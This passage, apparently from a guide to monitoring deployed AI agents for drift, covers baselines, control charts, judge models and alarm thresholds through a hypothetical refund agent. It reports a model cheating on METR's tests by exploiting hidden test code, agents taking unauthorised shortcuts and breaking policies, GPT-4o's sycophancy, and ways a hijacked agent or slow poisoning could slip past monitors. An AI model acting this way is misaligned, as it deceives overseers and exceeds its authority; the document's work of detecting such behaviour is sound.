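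### Requests that the benchmark lacks

Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards and customers ask for refunds on them. None of the 500 test cases involves a gift card, so these requests have a weight of zero in the adjusted rate. If they make up 6% of traffic and the agent solves 30% of them, the raw success rate falls from 88% to 84.5%, while the adjusted rate stays at 88%.

The program that sorts cases therefore needs a category for requests that match nothing in the benchmark. Without one, it will put requests about gift cards into the nearest existing category, which will lower that category's success rate. The operator can report the share of unmatched requests next to the adjusted rate and have staff score a sample of them. A growing share suggests that the benchmark no longer represents the job, whatever the success rate is.

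A low success rate on gift card requests isn't a deviation, because the baseline doesn't cover them, but it may still be unacceptable. The operator can send these requests to staff while it writes test cases for them. It should run the approved version of the agent on the new cases before adding them to the baseline, so that it can compare later versions with the approved one.

A task type in the benchmark may also be rare or absent in live traffic. If almost no customers return Christmas presents in July, for example, the live success rate for that type will be missing or will depend on a handful of runs. The operator can leave the type out of both sides of the comparison and rely on probes for it.

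### Comparing the mix of tool calls

One process metric worth comparing is the mix of tool calls, meaning each tool's share of all calls. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two mixes differ by comparing each of them with their average:

divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p is a tool's share in the baseline, q is its share in live runs, and m is the average of p and q. Both sums run over all the tools. The divergence is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common.

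Suppose every baseline run makes the usual six calls, one to each tool. After an update, the agent skips the refund policy call in half its runs, so the average falls to 5.5 calls per run.

| Tool | Baseline share (p) | Live share (q) | Average (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch refund policy | 16.7% | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| Each of the other five tools | 16.7% | 18.2% | 17.4% |

The first sum is 0.0086 and the second is 0.0101, so the divergence is about 0.009. The agent now grants half its refunds without reading the policy, but the divergence looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1.

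To interpret a divergence of 0.009, the operator needs to know how much divergence occurs when the agent is behaving properly. If every call were independent, chance alone would cause a divergence of about 0.0003 between the 500 benchmark runs and a day's traffic, so 0.009 would be a large change. But calls within a run depend on one another, so it is safer to measure the divergence between batches of the approved agent's runs.

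The divergence also does not detect some changes. If an agent starts making every call twice, its mix of calls stays the same, so the operator also needs to track the number of calls. The mix also stays the same if the agent starts issuing the refund before it reads the policy. Comparing the shares of consecutive pairs of calls, such as "policy, then refund", would reveal the new order.

### Comparing times and token counts

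Looping runs distort average running times and token counts. The Mann-Whitney U test avoids this because it uses only the order of the values. It compares every baseline run with every live run and counts the pairs in which the live run has the larger value. If nothing has changed, that should be about half of the pairs.

Suppose four baseline runs took 20, 22, 25 and 31 seconds, and four live runs took 24, 28, 33 and 90. If we compare every live run with every baseline run, the live run is slower in 13 of the 16 pairs, or 81%. With samples this small, chance produces an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown. The result would be the same if the slowest run had taken 9,000 seconds instead of 90.

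Because of that robustness, if 1% of runs start to loop and use fifty times the normal number of tokens, the test result will barely change, although the bill will rise by about half. Checking a high percentile, such as the level that only 0.5% of baseline runs exceed, would catch this.

In large samples, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. With 500 baseline runs and 10,000 live ones, for example, the result is significant if the live run has the larger value in 53% of pairs, instead of the 50% expected if nothing had changed. The operator should therefore look at the percentage of pairs as well as the significance.

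### A separate baseline for each goal

Both measures depend on the case mix. An agent doesn't need the refund tool to tell a customer where a parcel is, so a rise in delivery questions changes the mix of tool calls even if the agent is working properly.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by keeping a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals. MI9 is a framework for supervising agents while they run, developed at the bank Barclays. For each goal, it stores how often the agent uses each tool and how often each type of event occurs, such as setting a plan or reading memory. It then compares recent runs with that goal's baseline, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence for events and tools and the Mann-Whitney test for response times and resource use.

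A faulty or hijacked agent might declare a new goal to avoid comparison with the baseline for its old one. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information fit the declared goal. If a goal has no history, MI9 uses the baseline of a similar goal or starts with cautious thresholds. It treats detected drift as a risk factor, not a violation. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a trading agent changes the size of its positions while its stated goal remains "portfolio optimization". MI9 monitors the agent more closely and limits its position size until a person has reviewed the change.

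The design is sensible, but there is little evidence about how well it detects drift. The evaluation used 1,033 scenarios invented by one Gemini model. Another Gemini model wrote the agents' logs, and a third call to Gemini judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. These figures are for the whole framework, which also checks permissions and forbidden sequences of actions, and the evaluation did not measure the drift detector on its own. The reported false positive rate is the share of detections that were false, but an operator would want to know the share of sound runs that MI9 flags. Wang and colleagues accept that the framework still needs testing on live systems.

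### Comparing one run with the expected course

To help a customer whose run is going wrong, a monitor has to compare that single run, step by step, with how a sound run would go.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a monitor, LivePlan, for agents that fix software bugs. The agent's instructions are to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it, in that order. LivePlan keeps two simplified records of each run. The first is a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order of the actions, so an arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated an action. The second is a string of symbols, one per step, that shows which phase each step belongs to. A missing symbol means the agent skipped a phase, and a long series of the same symbol means it may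 be stuck.

Whenever the agent proposes an action, LivePlan provisionally adds it to both records and checks them for ten kinds of drift before the action takes effect. If it finds one of five kinds, such as submitting a patch without validating it or repeating the same loop, it blocks the action and sends the agent advice instead. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed so that the run can't stall forever. The other five kinds, such as spending a long time searching the code, may be legitimate on a hard problem, so LivePlan allows the action and adds advice. The advice is a stock message or a suggestion from a second, stronger language model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps.

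Liu and colleagues used ordinary runs to decide when an agent counts as stuck. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in unsuccessful ones, so they set the threshold at seven. They tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro and compared it with a version that had no monitor and asked the stronger model for advice every five steps.

| Model doing the work | No advice | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
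| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

For the first two models, more than half the gain came simply from having a stronger model's advice. The monitor itself added 2 to 5 points, mainly because it caused fewer successful runs to fail. Advice every five steps turned slightly more failed runs into successes than LivePlan did (99 against 92), but it also turned four times as many successful runs into failures (44 against 11). On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the three models' success rates by 5 to 11 points. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since most results come from single runs. When Liu and colleagues kept only the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which two ordinary runs had agreed, the gains over no advice shrank to between 3 and 10 points. All three models are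 well behind the strongest agents of late 2026, which may drift less often or in other ways.

LivePlan's signals would make a poor alarm. On average, 86% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified contained at least one kind of drift. Even if every failed run drifted, more than half of the successful runs must have drifted too. LivePlan intervened in 83% to 94% of its SWE-bench Pro runs. That is tolerable when each intervention is advice that costs a few cents, but if each signal sent a case to an employee, employees would have to handle most of the agent's cases.

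The refund agent is expected to make its usual six tool calls in their usual order. A monitor could block any refund the agent tries to issue before reading the policy, and send a reminder after three identical lookups. The shop would have to base its thresholds on its own approved runs, with separate ones for voucher cases, which need more lookups. The refund for the toaster instead of the kettle would still go through, because the agent made all six calls in the right order.

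### Fixed and moving baselines

When an operator follows a metric from day to day, it needs a rule for how far the metric may move. A common rule comes from the control charts that factories have used since the 1920s:

control limits = mean ± k × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from a period when the process was sound, and k sets how sensitive the chart is. Suppose the daily share of cases the refund agent hands to a person averages 7% over its first 28 days, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. With k = 3, the limits are 5.8% and 8.2%.

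The operator can keep these limits until it approves new ones, or recalculate them every day from the previous 28 days. If the shop starts selling furniture and the handover rate settles at 9% for good reasons, fixed limits will raise an alarm nearly every day until someone updates them, while limits recalculated daily will adjust automatically.

Unfortunately, moving limits adjust to faults in the same way. If a fault had pushed the rate to 9%, the moving chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. But the higher values then enter the calculation, raising the mean and widening the limits. By the fifth day, an alarm would be unlikely even though the fault was still there. An operator who dismissed the first alarms as a blip would probably get no further warning.

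A slow change may never raise an alarm if the limits are set around a moving average. Suppose the handover rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. Each day's rate is then only about 0.3 points above the average of the previous 28 days, well within limits of about 1.3 points either side. After a year, the rate has doubled to 14.3%. It would have reached the fixed upper limit of 8.2% after 60 days.

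*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated group of five GPT-4o-mini agents that learn from one another. The agents shared a set of 50 questions. The answers to 40 of them never changed, while each of the other ten answers had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent began with the answers to a different part of the set and could learn the rest only by asking the others. The researchers condensed all the agents' answers at each step into a single number describing the state of the group, and drew control charts for that number.

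With fixed limits set from steps 100 to 300, the number later drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated false alarms, when the agents were only adapting to a changing world. With moving limits based on the previous 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them.

The researchers then made one agent start giving a planted answer at step 400, in up to 75% of its replies. When the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When the agent took 800 steps to reach it, the limits drifted with the group and the number stayed mostly within them. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly after this slow attack and settled at a lower level than after the sudden one. The researchers repeated a similar comparison 100 times, with a simple program in place of the language model. With k = 5, the chart responded hardly more often to the slow attack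 than to no attack.

Helm and colleagues prove the general point for a lasting shift that changes only the average. Once the window contains only values from after the shift, the chance of an alarm is the same as it was before the shift. They add that CUSUM, a chart that accumulates small deviations over time, has the same problem if it takes its reference from recent data. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every hostile change.

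The proof assumes that a sound system's values vary independently around a constant mean, which was not true even in the simulation. The agents were also far simpler than commercial ones, and the researchers calculated their summary number from the whole history, including steps that would not yet have happened during live monitoring. The weakness of moving limits doesn't depend on those details, though, because it also affects the handover rate, which is monitored using only an average and a standard deviation.

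The refund agent's operator can use both moving and fixed limits. Moving limits can catch sudden changes in live process metrics, as long as the operator leaves flagged days out of the window until someone has explained them. A fixed limit can require a person's approval if the moving average drifts too far from its approved value. Probes help that person decide. If live handovers have doubled but the agent still hands over 7% of the benchmark cases, the customers have probably changed. A doubling in both suggests a change in the agent or its tools.

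### A change in behaviour or in the record

A metric can also move because the software starts recording something differently. In April 2026, an analysis of Claude Code sessions set off a dispute over this. Stella Laurenzo, whom TechRadar describes as AMD's AI director, published the analysis as issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, and wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. The full text, also available as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning from 30 January to 1 April.

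InfoQ (2026) overstated the case in calling the report an independent audit. The model suspected of getting worse, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote it from the logs of Ben Vanik, a user who already believed that the model had declined. Vanik had also lost most of his January logs, so the baseline covered only two weeks.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
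| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also counted how often Claude stopped work early. Vanik had written a program that searched Claude's closing messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?" and made Claude continue when it found one. The program did this 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date.

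Reasoning was the most disputed measure. Until 4 March, the logs contained the text of every reasoning block. Over the next week the text disappeared, and from 12 March every block was blank. The analysis linked this to the decline in quality. It also estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a signature attached to each block. In the 7,146 blocks that still had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and about 600 after 12 March.

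Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that a "UI-only change" had caused the blank blocks. He said Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning, which made it respond faster, but the model still reasoned as before. Transcripts on a user's computer would then lack the raw reasoning text, and a model analysing them might not detect that any reasoning had taken place. Cherny also named two changes that did affect how much the model reasoned. Claude Code began letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think on 9 February, and lowered the default effort in early March.

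If Cherny is right, the text disappeared only because of a change in what was recorded. That change doesn't explain the estimated fall to 720 characters, which happened in February, when the logs still contained all the text. Of the two changes he named, only the first came early enough to have caused that fall. In the discussion under Cherny's reply, a user called noxa, who says he wrote the report, objected that the reasoning stayed short even with maximum effort and with the February change switched off. The estimate for late March is less certain than the one for February, because once the text was gone, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether signatures still matched its length.

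Hiding the reasoning could not have affected the count of files Claude read before an edit, because the tool calls remained in the logs. The fall from 6.6 to 2.0 is therefore a real difference in what Claude did, but the work had also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the last. Projects may need more reading at the start and more editing later, which would lower the ratio even if the agent had not changed. The weekly ratio had already dropped to 2.8 by mid-February, which suggests that the March expansion was not the only cause. Comparing similar tasks within the same project would separate these explanations better than the overall ratio can.

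The count of early stops is the weakest of the measures. Vanik added each phrase to his program after Claude had used it to stop work, so the count may be zero before March partly because nobody was counting yet. Running the finished list of phrases over the February transcripts would give a fair comparison.

Later evidence suggests that some of the change in behaviour was real. Cherny read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, and Anthropic's records showed that the effort setting had been high throughout. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. The user chose these transcripts because they were bad, so they can't establish how common the problem was, but the display change could not have distorted the records because they came from Anthropic's side. Anthropic's later investigation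 also traced the wider complaints to real faults in the harness.

The refund agent's operator can guard against the same confusion by counting important events in two places. Suppose an update to the agent's framework stops recording repeated tool calls. The traces will show fewer calls per run, but the payment service's own log will show as many requests as before, which suggests that the recording changed and not the agent. The operator should also note the date of every change to logging or display beside the metrics. Before a recording change goes live, the operator can run the same probes on the unchanged agent with the old and new software. Any difference beyond the normal variation between runs comes from the recording, and the operator can correct the baseline for it.

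## Deciding which deviations count as failures

A busy agent departs from its baseline almost every day. Its runs get slightly longer, a few repeat a lookup, or handovers rise after a holiday. The operator can't investigate everything, so it has to choose in advance which deviations to treat as signs of failure. Measuring a deviation doesn't show whether it is a failure. Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, it measured a small loss and judged it acceptable, but many users disagreed.

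### Three kinds of failure signal

| Kind of signal | Example from the refund agent | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden action | A $140 refund that no employee approved | One event is enough |
| Departure from normal procedure | A refund issued before the agent reads the policy | Check that run |
| Shift in a rate | Handovers rise from 7% of cases to 9% | Use a statistical test |

A forbidden action is a failure regardless of the baseline. The refund agent's clean benchmark test was compatible with as many as 60 unauthorised refunds a day, so the first one in service may not mean the agent has changed. The operator should act anyway, because the agent has broken a requirement. This rule suits actions that a program can recognise with near certainty, for example by comparing the payment log with the refund limit and the list of approvals. Rudeness to a customer is a matter of judgement,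 so the operator should check the run if a case is suspected.

Departures from normal procedure are often harmless. Most ordinary coding runs in the LivePlan experiments contained at least one kind of drift, including many that succeeded. So someone has to check the order and decide whether the refund was right. A judge model can help, but its verdict may be unreliable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judge models on finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. The three main judges, from different model families, chose the same step in only 3 of 57 failed runs. Judges from the GPT-6 family also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but a judge that reported mistakes that often would send nearly every unusual run to staff.

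A rate can shift even when every run looks acceptable on its own. Each extra handover might be a sensible decision, so only a statistical comparison with the baseline shows that there are too many.

The same behaviour can need more than one rule, depending on how often it occurs. An employee can check a single refund that the agent issued before reading the policy. If the agent does this in half the day's runs, the operator should look for a change in the agent or its instructions instead of having someone read 5,000 traces.

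### When outcome and process disagree

When the success rate falls but the process metrics stay normal, the agent may be taking the right steps with the wrong details, as it did when it refunded a toaster instead of a kettle. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) produced this kind of error deliberately in an experiment with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A program replaced one detail in each agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London. Gurram compared 1,085 of these runs with unaltered runs of the same task by the same model.

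The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% overall, and from 26.3% to 71.0% among runs in which every call executed without an error. The agents rarely detected that they had the wrong city or the wrong patient. In 157 of the 286 cases where the change turned a correct result into a wrong one, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. A check for repeated tool errors did not help, because it flagged 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered ones.

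If an agent succeeds less often while its process stays normal, the agent isn't necessarily at fault. The shop's order database might be returning old records, or the customers or the judge might have changed.

If the process changes while the success rate stays the same, the agent or its tools are working differently, but customers may be no worse off. The shop's second identity check had this effect. The agent might also be making more mistakes and correcting them, which takes extra time and tokens, or it might have found a shorter route. More worryingly, it might have dropped a safeguard that rarely matters. An agent that stops reading the refund policy will still get most refunds right until the policy changes.

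Even the length of a run is an ambiguous sign of failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 coding runs. Failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but the relationship often reversed when the researchers compared different agents on the same task. So if the refund agent's operator switches to a model that takes more steps, longer runs are weak evidence of more failures.

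The easiest combination to overlook is the remaining one, in which the agent matches the baseline on both success and process but breaks a constraint. For example, it might issue a refund correctly but tell the customer about someone else's order.

### Successful runs that break the rules

Violations of this kind can be common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. They disqualified any successful run in which the agent broke or misstated a policy, misreported data, claimed something it had not done, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. GPT-5 judged the runs on these six conditions.

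| Model, shop tasks | Success rate | Success without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Across both sets of tasks, between 27% and 78% of each model's successes contained a violation. Mistral's model had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi's on the shop tasks but came last when violations were counted. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge disqualified and agreed with about 94% of its decisions. This check could find violations that the judge reported wrongly, but not those it missed. The conditions are also broad, so a run could fail them by describing a rule wrongly even if it paid the right refund.

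*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks only at agents that exceed their authority without an attacker prompting them. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox. The benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance and online shopping. Each task has a permitted route that is sufficient but takes some effort, and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to use. A program detects violations by comparing tool calls with a list of unauthorised ones, and a judge decides whether the agent completed the task. The full study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs.

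| Model | Success | Unauthorised action | Success without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Based on the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 92% of the runs with an unauthorised action succeeded, compared with 93% of the runs without one. For this model and these tasks, a run's success is therefore almost no evidence of whether the agent stayed within its authority. The shortcuts were mostly avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model completed the task at least once without a violation.

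These rates don't estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents and kept only those where an agent took an unauthorised step in at least two of eight trial runs. People who checked 20 tasks also found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them. But the violations were consistent in the three models that strayed most often. If a task led to a violation in any of four runs, it did so in about 85% of the runs on average. The refund agent's operator could therefore add a few cases with tempting shortcuts to its own benchmark and expect repeated runs to reveal most of the shortcuts the agent habitually takes.

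Some rule violations are too minor to justify an alarm. *τ²-bench*, a successor to τ-bench, forbids an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude did this in 128 of 140 traces, often with no effect on the result. If an operator suspended the agent for every such violation, the agent would rarely be in service. The list of forbidden actions should include only those that justify interrupting the service after a single occurrence. The operator can track how often the others occur.

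### Scores that are too good

A rise in the success rate can also signal a failure, though operators naturally look for falls. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about ten hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

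METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

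| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The test suite also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

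After considering other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. When a score jumps, an operator can make a similar check by looking for the same improvement in measurements that don't rely on the suspect test.

The operator should test for changes in both directions, because a metric can improve without the agent getting better. Suppose the refund agent's success rate on complex cases rises from 60% to 85% after an update. The new model may be better, but it may also have found the answers in a folder left open in the test environment, or the grader may have started to pass unfinished refunds. If the rise appears only in live runs, customers may be sending easier cases, or the agent may be granting every request and leaving the judge nothing to object to. Reading 20 of the newly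 successful traces would probably distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a fall in handovers from 7% to 2% could mean that the agent is deciding cases it should pass to a person.

A lower violation rate can also be misleading. When Cao, Zeng and colleagues put one Qwen model into a harness that separates planning from execution, its rate of unauthorised actions fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs without violations fell from 94% to 23%. The model became safer mainly because it got much less done, so a violation rate is meaningful only alongside the share of runs that succeed without violations.

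### Warning signs and random flagging

After a failure, it is usually easy to find something in the trace that should have raised suspicion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from public collections. In each run, a group of agents worked together on a long task. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the error.

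A Claude model annotated these traces, and the study did not have humans check the full annotations. In the runs with human labels for the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the label 59% of the time.

The study includes only failed runs, which is a bigger difficulty for monitoring. Successful runs might contain just as many contradictions, which the agents resolved or which didn't matter. A warning sign helps predict failure only if it is more common in runs that fail. The simplest test is to compare it with flagging runs at random at the same rate.

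Gurram's study shows why the comparison matters. Besides altering tool calls, Gurram tested a rule-based monitor that withholds an agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor needs no language model and takes about seven millionths of a second per trace. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, which looks impressive for so little computation.

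However, the monitor withheld the answer on 33.5% of the tasks. Withholding the same share at random would also have removed about a third of the wrong answers:

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

Of the 23-point improvement, nearly 19 points came from answering fewer questions and only about 4 from withholding answers that were more likely to be wrong. The rule about tool errors did better than chance, since 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% overall. The rule about unsupported numbers did worse than chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

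Even the 4 points may not be real, because they depend on a crude test that accepts an answer if it shares certain words with a reference text, and those texts mostly describe the task without giving its answer. Gurram later rescored the runs with a stricter program that checked the tool calls and the values they returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks that the program could score. In a comparison run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 expected if the 186 had been picked at random. Some of that shortfall may be chance variation between runs, but the result does not support the monitor. Gurram has withdrawn the claim, from earlier versions of the paper, that the monitor reduces false answers on every model that calls tools.

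An operator can summarise the comparison with random flagging in one number, which statisticians call lift:

lift = (share of flagged runs that are bad) ÷ (share of all runs that are bad)

A lift of 1 means the signal is no better at finding failures than picking runs at random. Gurram's monitor had a lift of about 1.2 by the crude test and 0.8 by the strict one. The requirement to predict failure applies only to signals that stand in for it, such as long runs or repeated lookups. An unauthorised refund is exempt because it is already a failure.

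### Hard cases and bad runs

A signal can find more bad runs than random flagging and still give no information about the run it flags. Suppose the refund agent's operator flags every run with more than nine tool calls. This flags 500 runs a day, of which staff find 95 to be bad. A random 500 would contain about 60 bad runs, so the signal has a lift of about 1.6.

But voucher cases need more lookups, and the agent fails them more often. If 200 of the flagged runs were voucher cases and 300 were simple ones, the approved agent's ordinary failure rates would predict (200 × 40%) + (300 × 5%), or 95 bad runs. Flagging runs by their number of tool calls has only picked out the harder cases, which the operator could have found before the run by checking for a voucher. A fairer comparison is with a random selection of runs that has the same mix of cases.

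Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this problem in research on predicting agent failures. Such studies often report the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Published results are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but they usually combine runs of many tasks.

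The researchers illustrate the effect with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Yet it uses no information from the runs themselves and can't distinguish failures from successes within either task.

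In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that did not read the beginning of the trace scored 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 within each task. Predictors that did read it mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task by the same model. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping suspicious runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

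In that collection, prediction improved from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but in another it stayed at chance. Most of the evidence is from coding agents, and the result may differ for shorter customer-service runs. Still, it suggests that the refund agent's monitor should check a run just before the payment, when it has the most evidence and can still prevent the loss. A signal that identifies only hard cases can instead help decide which cases to give to staff from the start.

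### Ranking signals by their consequences

Lift measures how well a signal finds bad runs, but not how serious they are. Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how much failure detection an agent needs, and an operator can adapt them to rank individual signals.

- Stakes are the seriousness of a failure. Access to personal or financial data raises them, as does the power to create legal liability through a message, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes tasks.
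- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Partnership on AI classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines tools freely, or remembers earlier sessions, can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed workflow.

For the refund agent, the ranking might look like this:

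| Signal | Stakes | Can the shop undo the harm? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message reveals another customer's address | High | No | Suspend the agent and notify both customers |
| Refund without authority | High | Seldom | Suspend the agent and check recent payments |
| Message contains an invented policy | High | Partly, with a correction | Correct it and search for similar messages |
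| Refund issued before reading the policy | Moderate | Seldom | Check the run the same day |
| One extra tool call per run | Low | No harm to undo | Review the next morning |

Affordances are not in the table because they belong to the agent as a whole, but they can still change the ranking. If the refund agent keeps notes between conversations, a wrong note about a customer's order could affect every later conversation with that customer. The mistake would then require a search for every run that used the note, rather than a check of one run.

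The factors don't include frequency, and Partnership on AI's examples provide no scale for weighing one factor against another. If the agent overpays by $7 in 300 runs a day, the shop loses $2,100 daily, more than it would lose from one unauthorised refund of $140. An error that is small in one run can therefore signal a serious failure if it happens often enough.

An operator should also be careful not to treat a failure as reversible just because the agent can be restarted. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

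### Behaviour that nobody measures

All these rules work only if somebody anticipated the behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a chat assistant, not an agent carrying out tasks with tools, but an agent's testing could easily have the same gap.

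OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Benchmark results generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the positive measurements against the testers' unease and released the update.

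OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that several changes to the model's training contributed to its flattery, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used such ratings, so flattery could have raised the model's score. A refund agent that learned to give customers whatever they demanded could likewise score better on most of the shop's live measures.

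OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good. That seems right for a release, where a delay does little harm compared with what a bad update could do. How much weight to give a tester's unease in daily monitoring is less clear. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be sound, so we can't tell from this case how well unease predicts a fault.

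The refund agent's operator can at least make it likely that someone will notice. Employees who audit runs can read a few random traces each week without a checklist and write down anything that seems strange. If several of them independently report that the agent gives in too easily, the operator can turn the complaint into a metric, such as the share of refunds that the agent first refused and then granted without new evidence. It can immediately compute a baseline for that metric from the approved version's benchmark traces, provided that it kept the full traces and that some of the test customers argued back.

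## Setting thresholds between missed incidents and false alarms

The operator responds to any forbidden action, even a single one. Every other signal varies in strength, so the operator has to set a threshold for responding to it. Lowering the threshold catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms about sound runs.

### Two kinds of mistake

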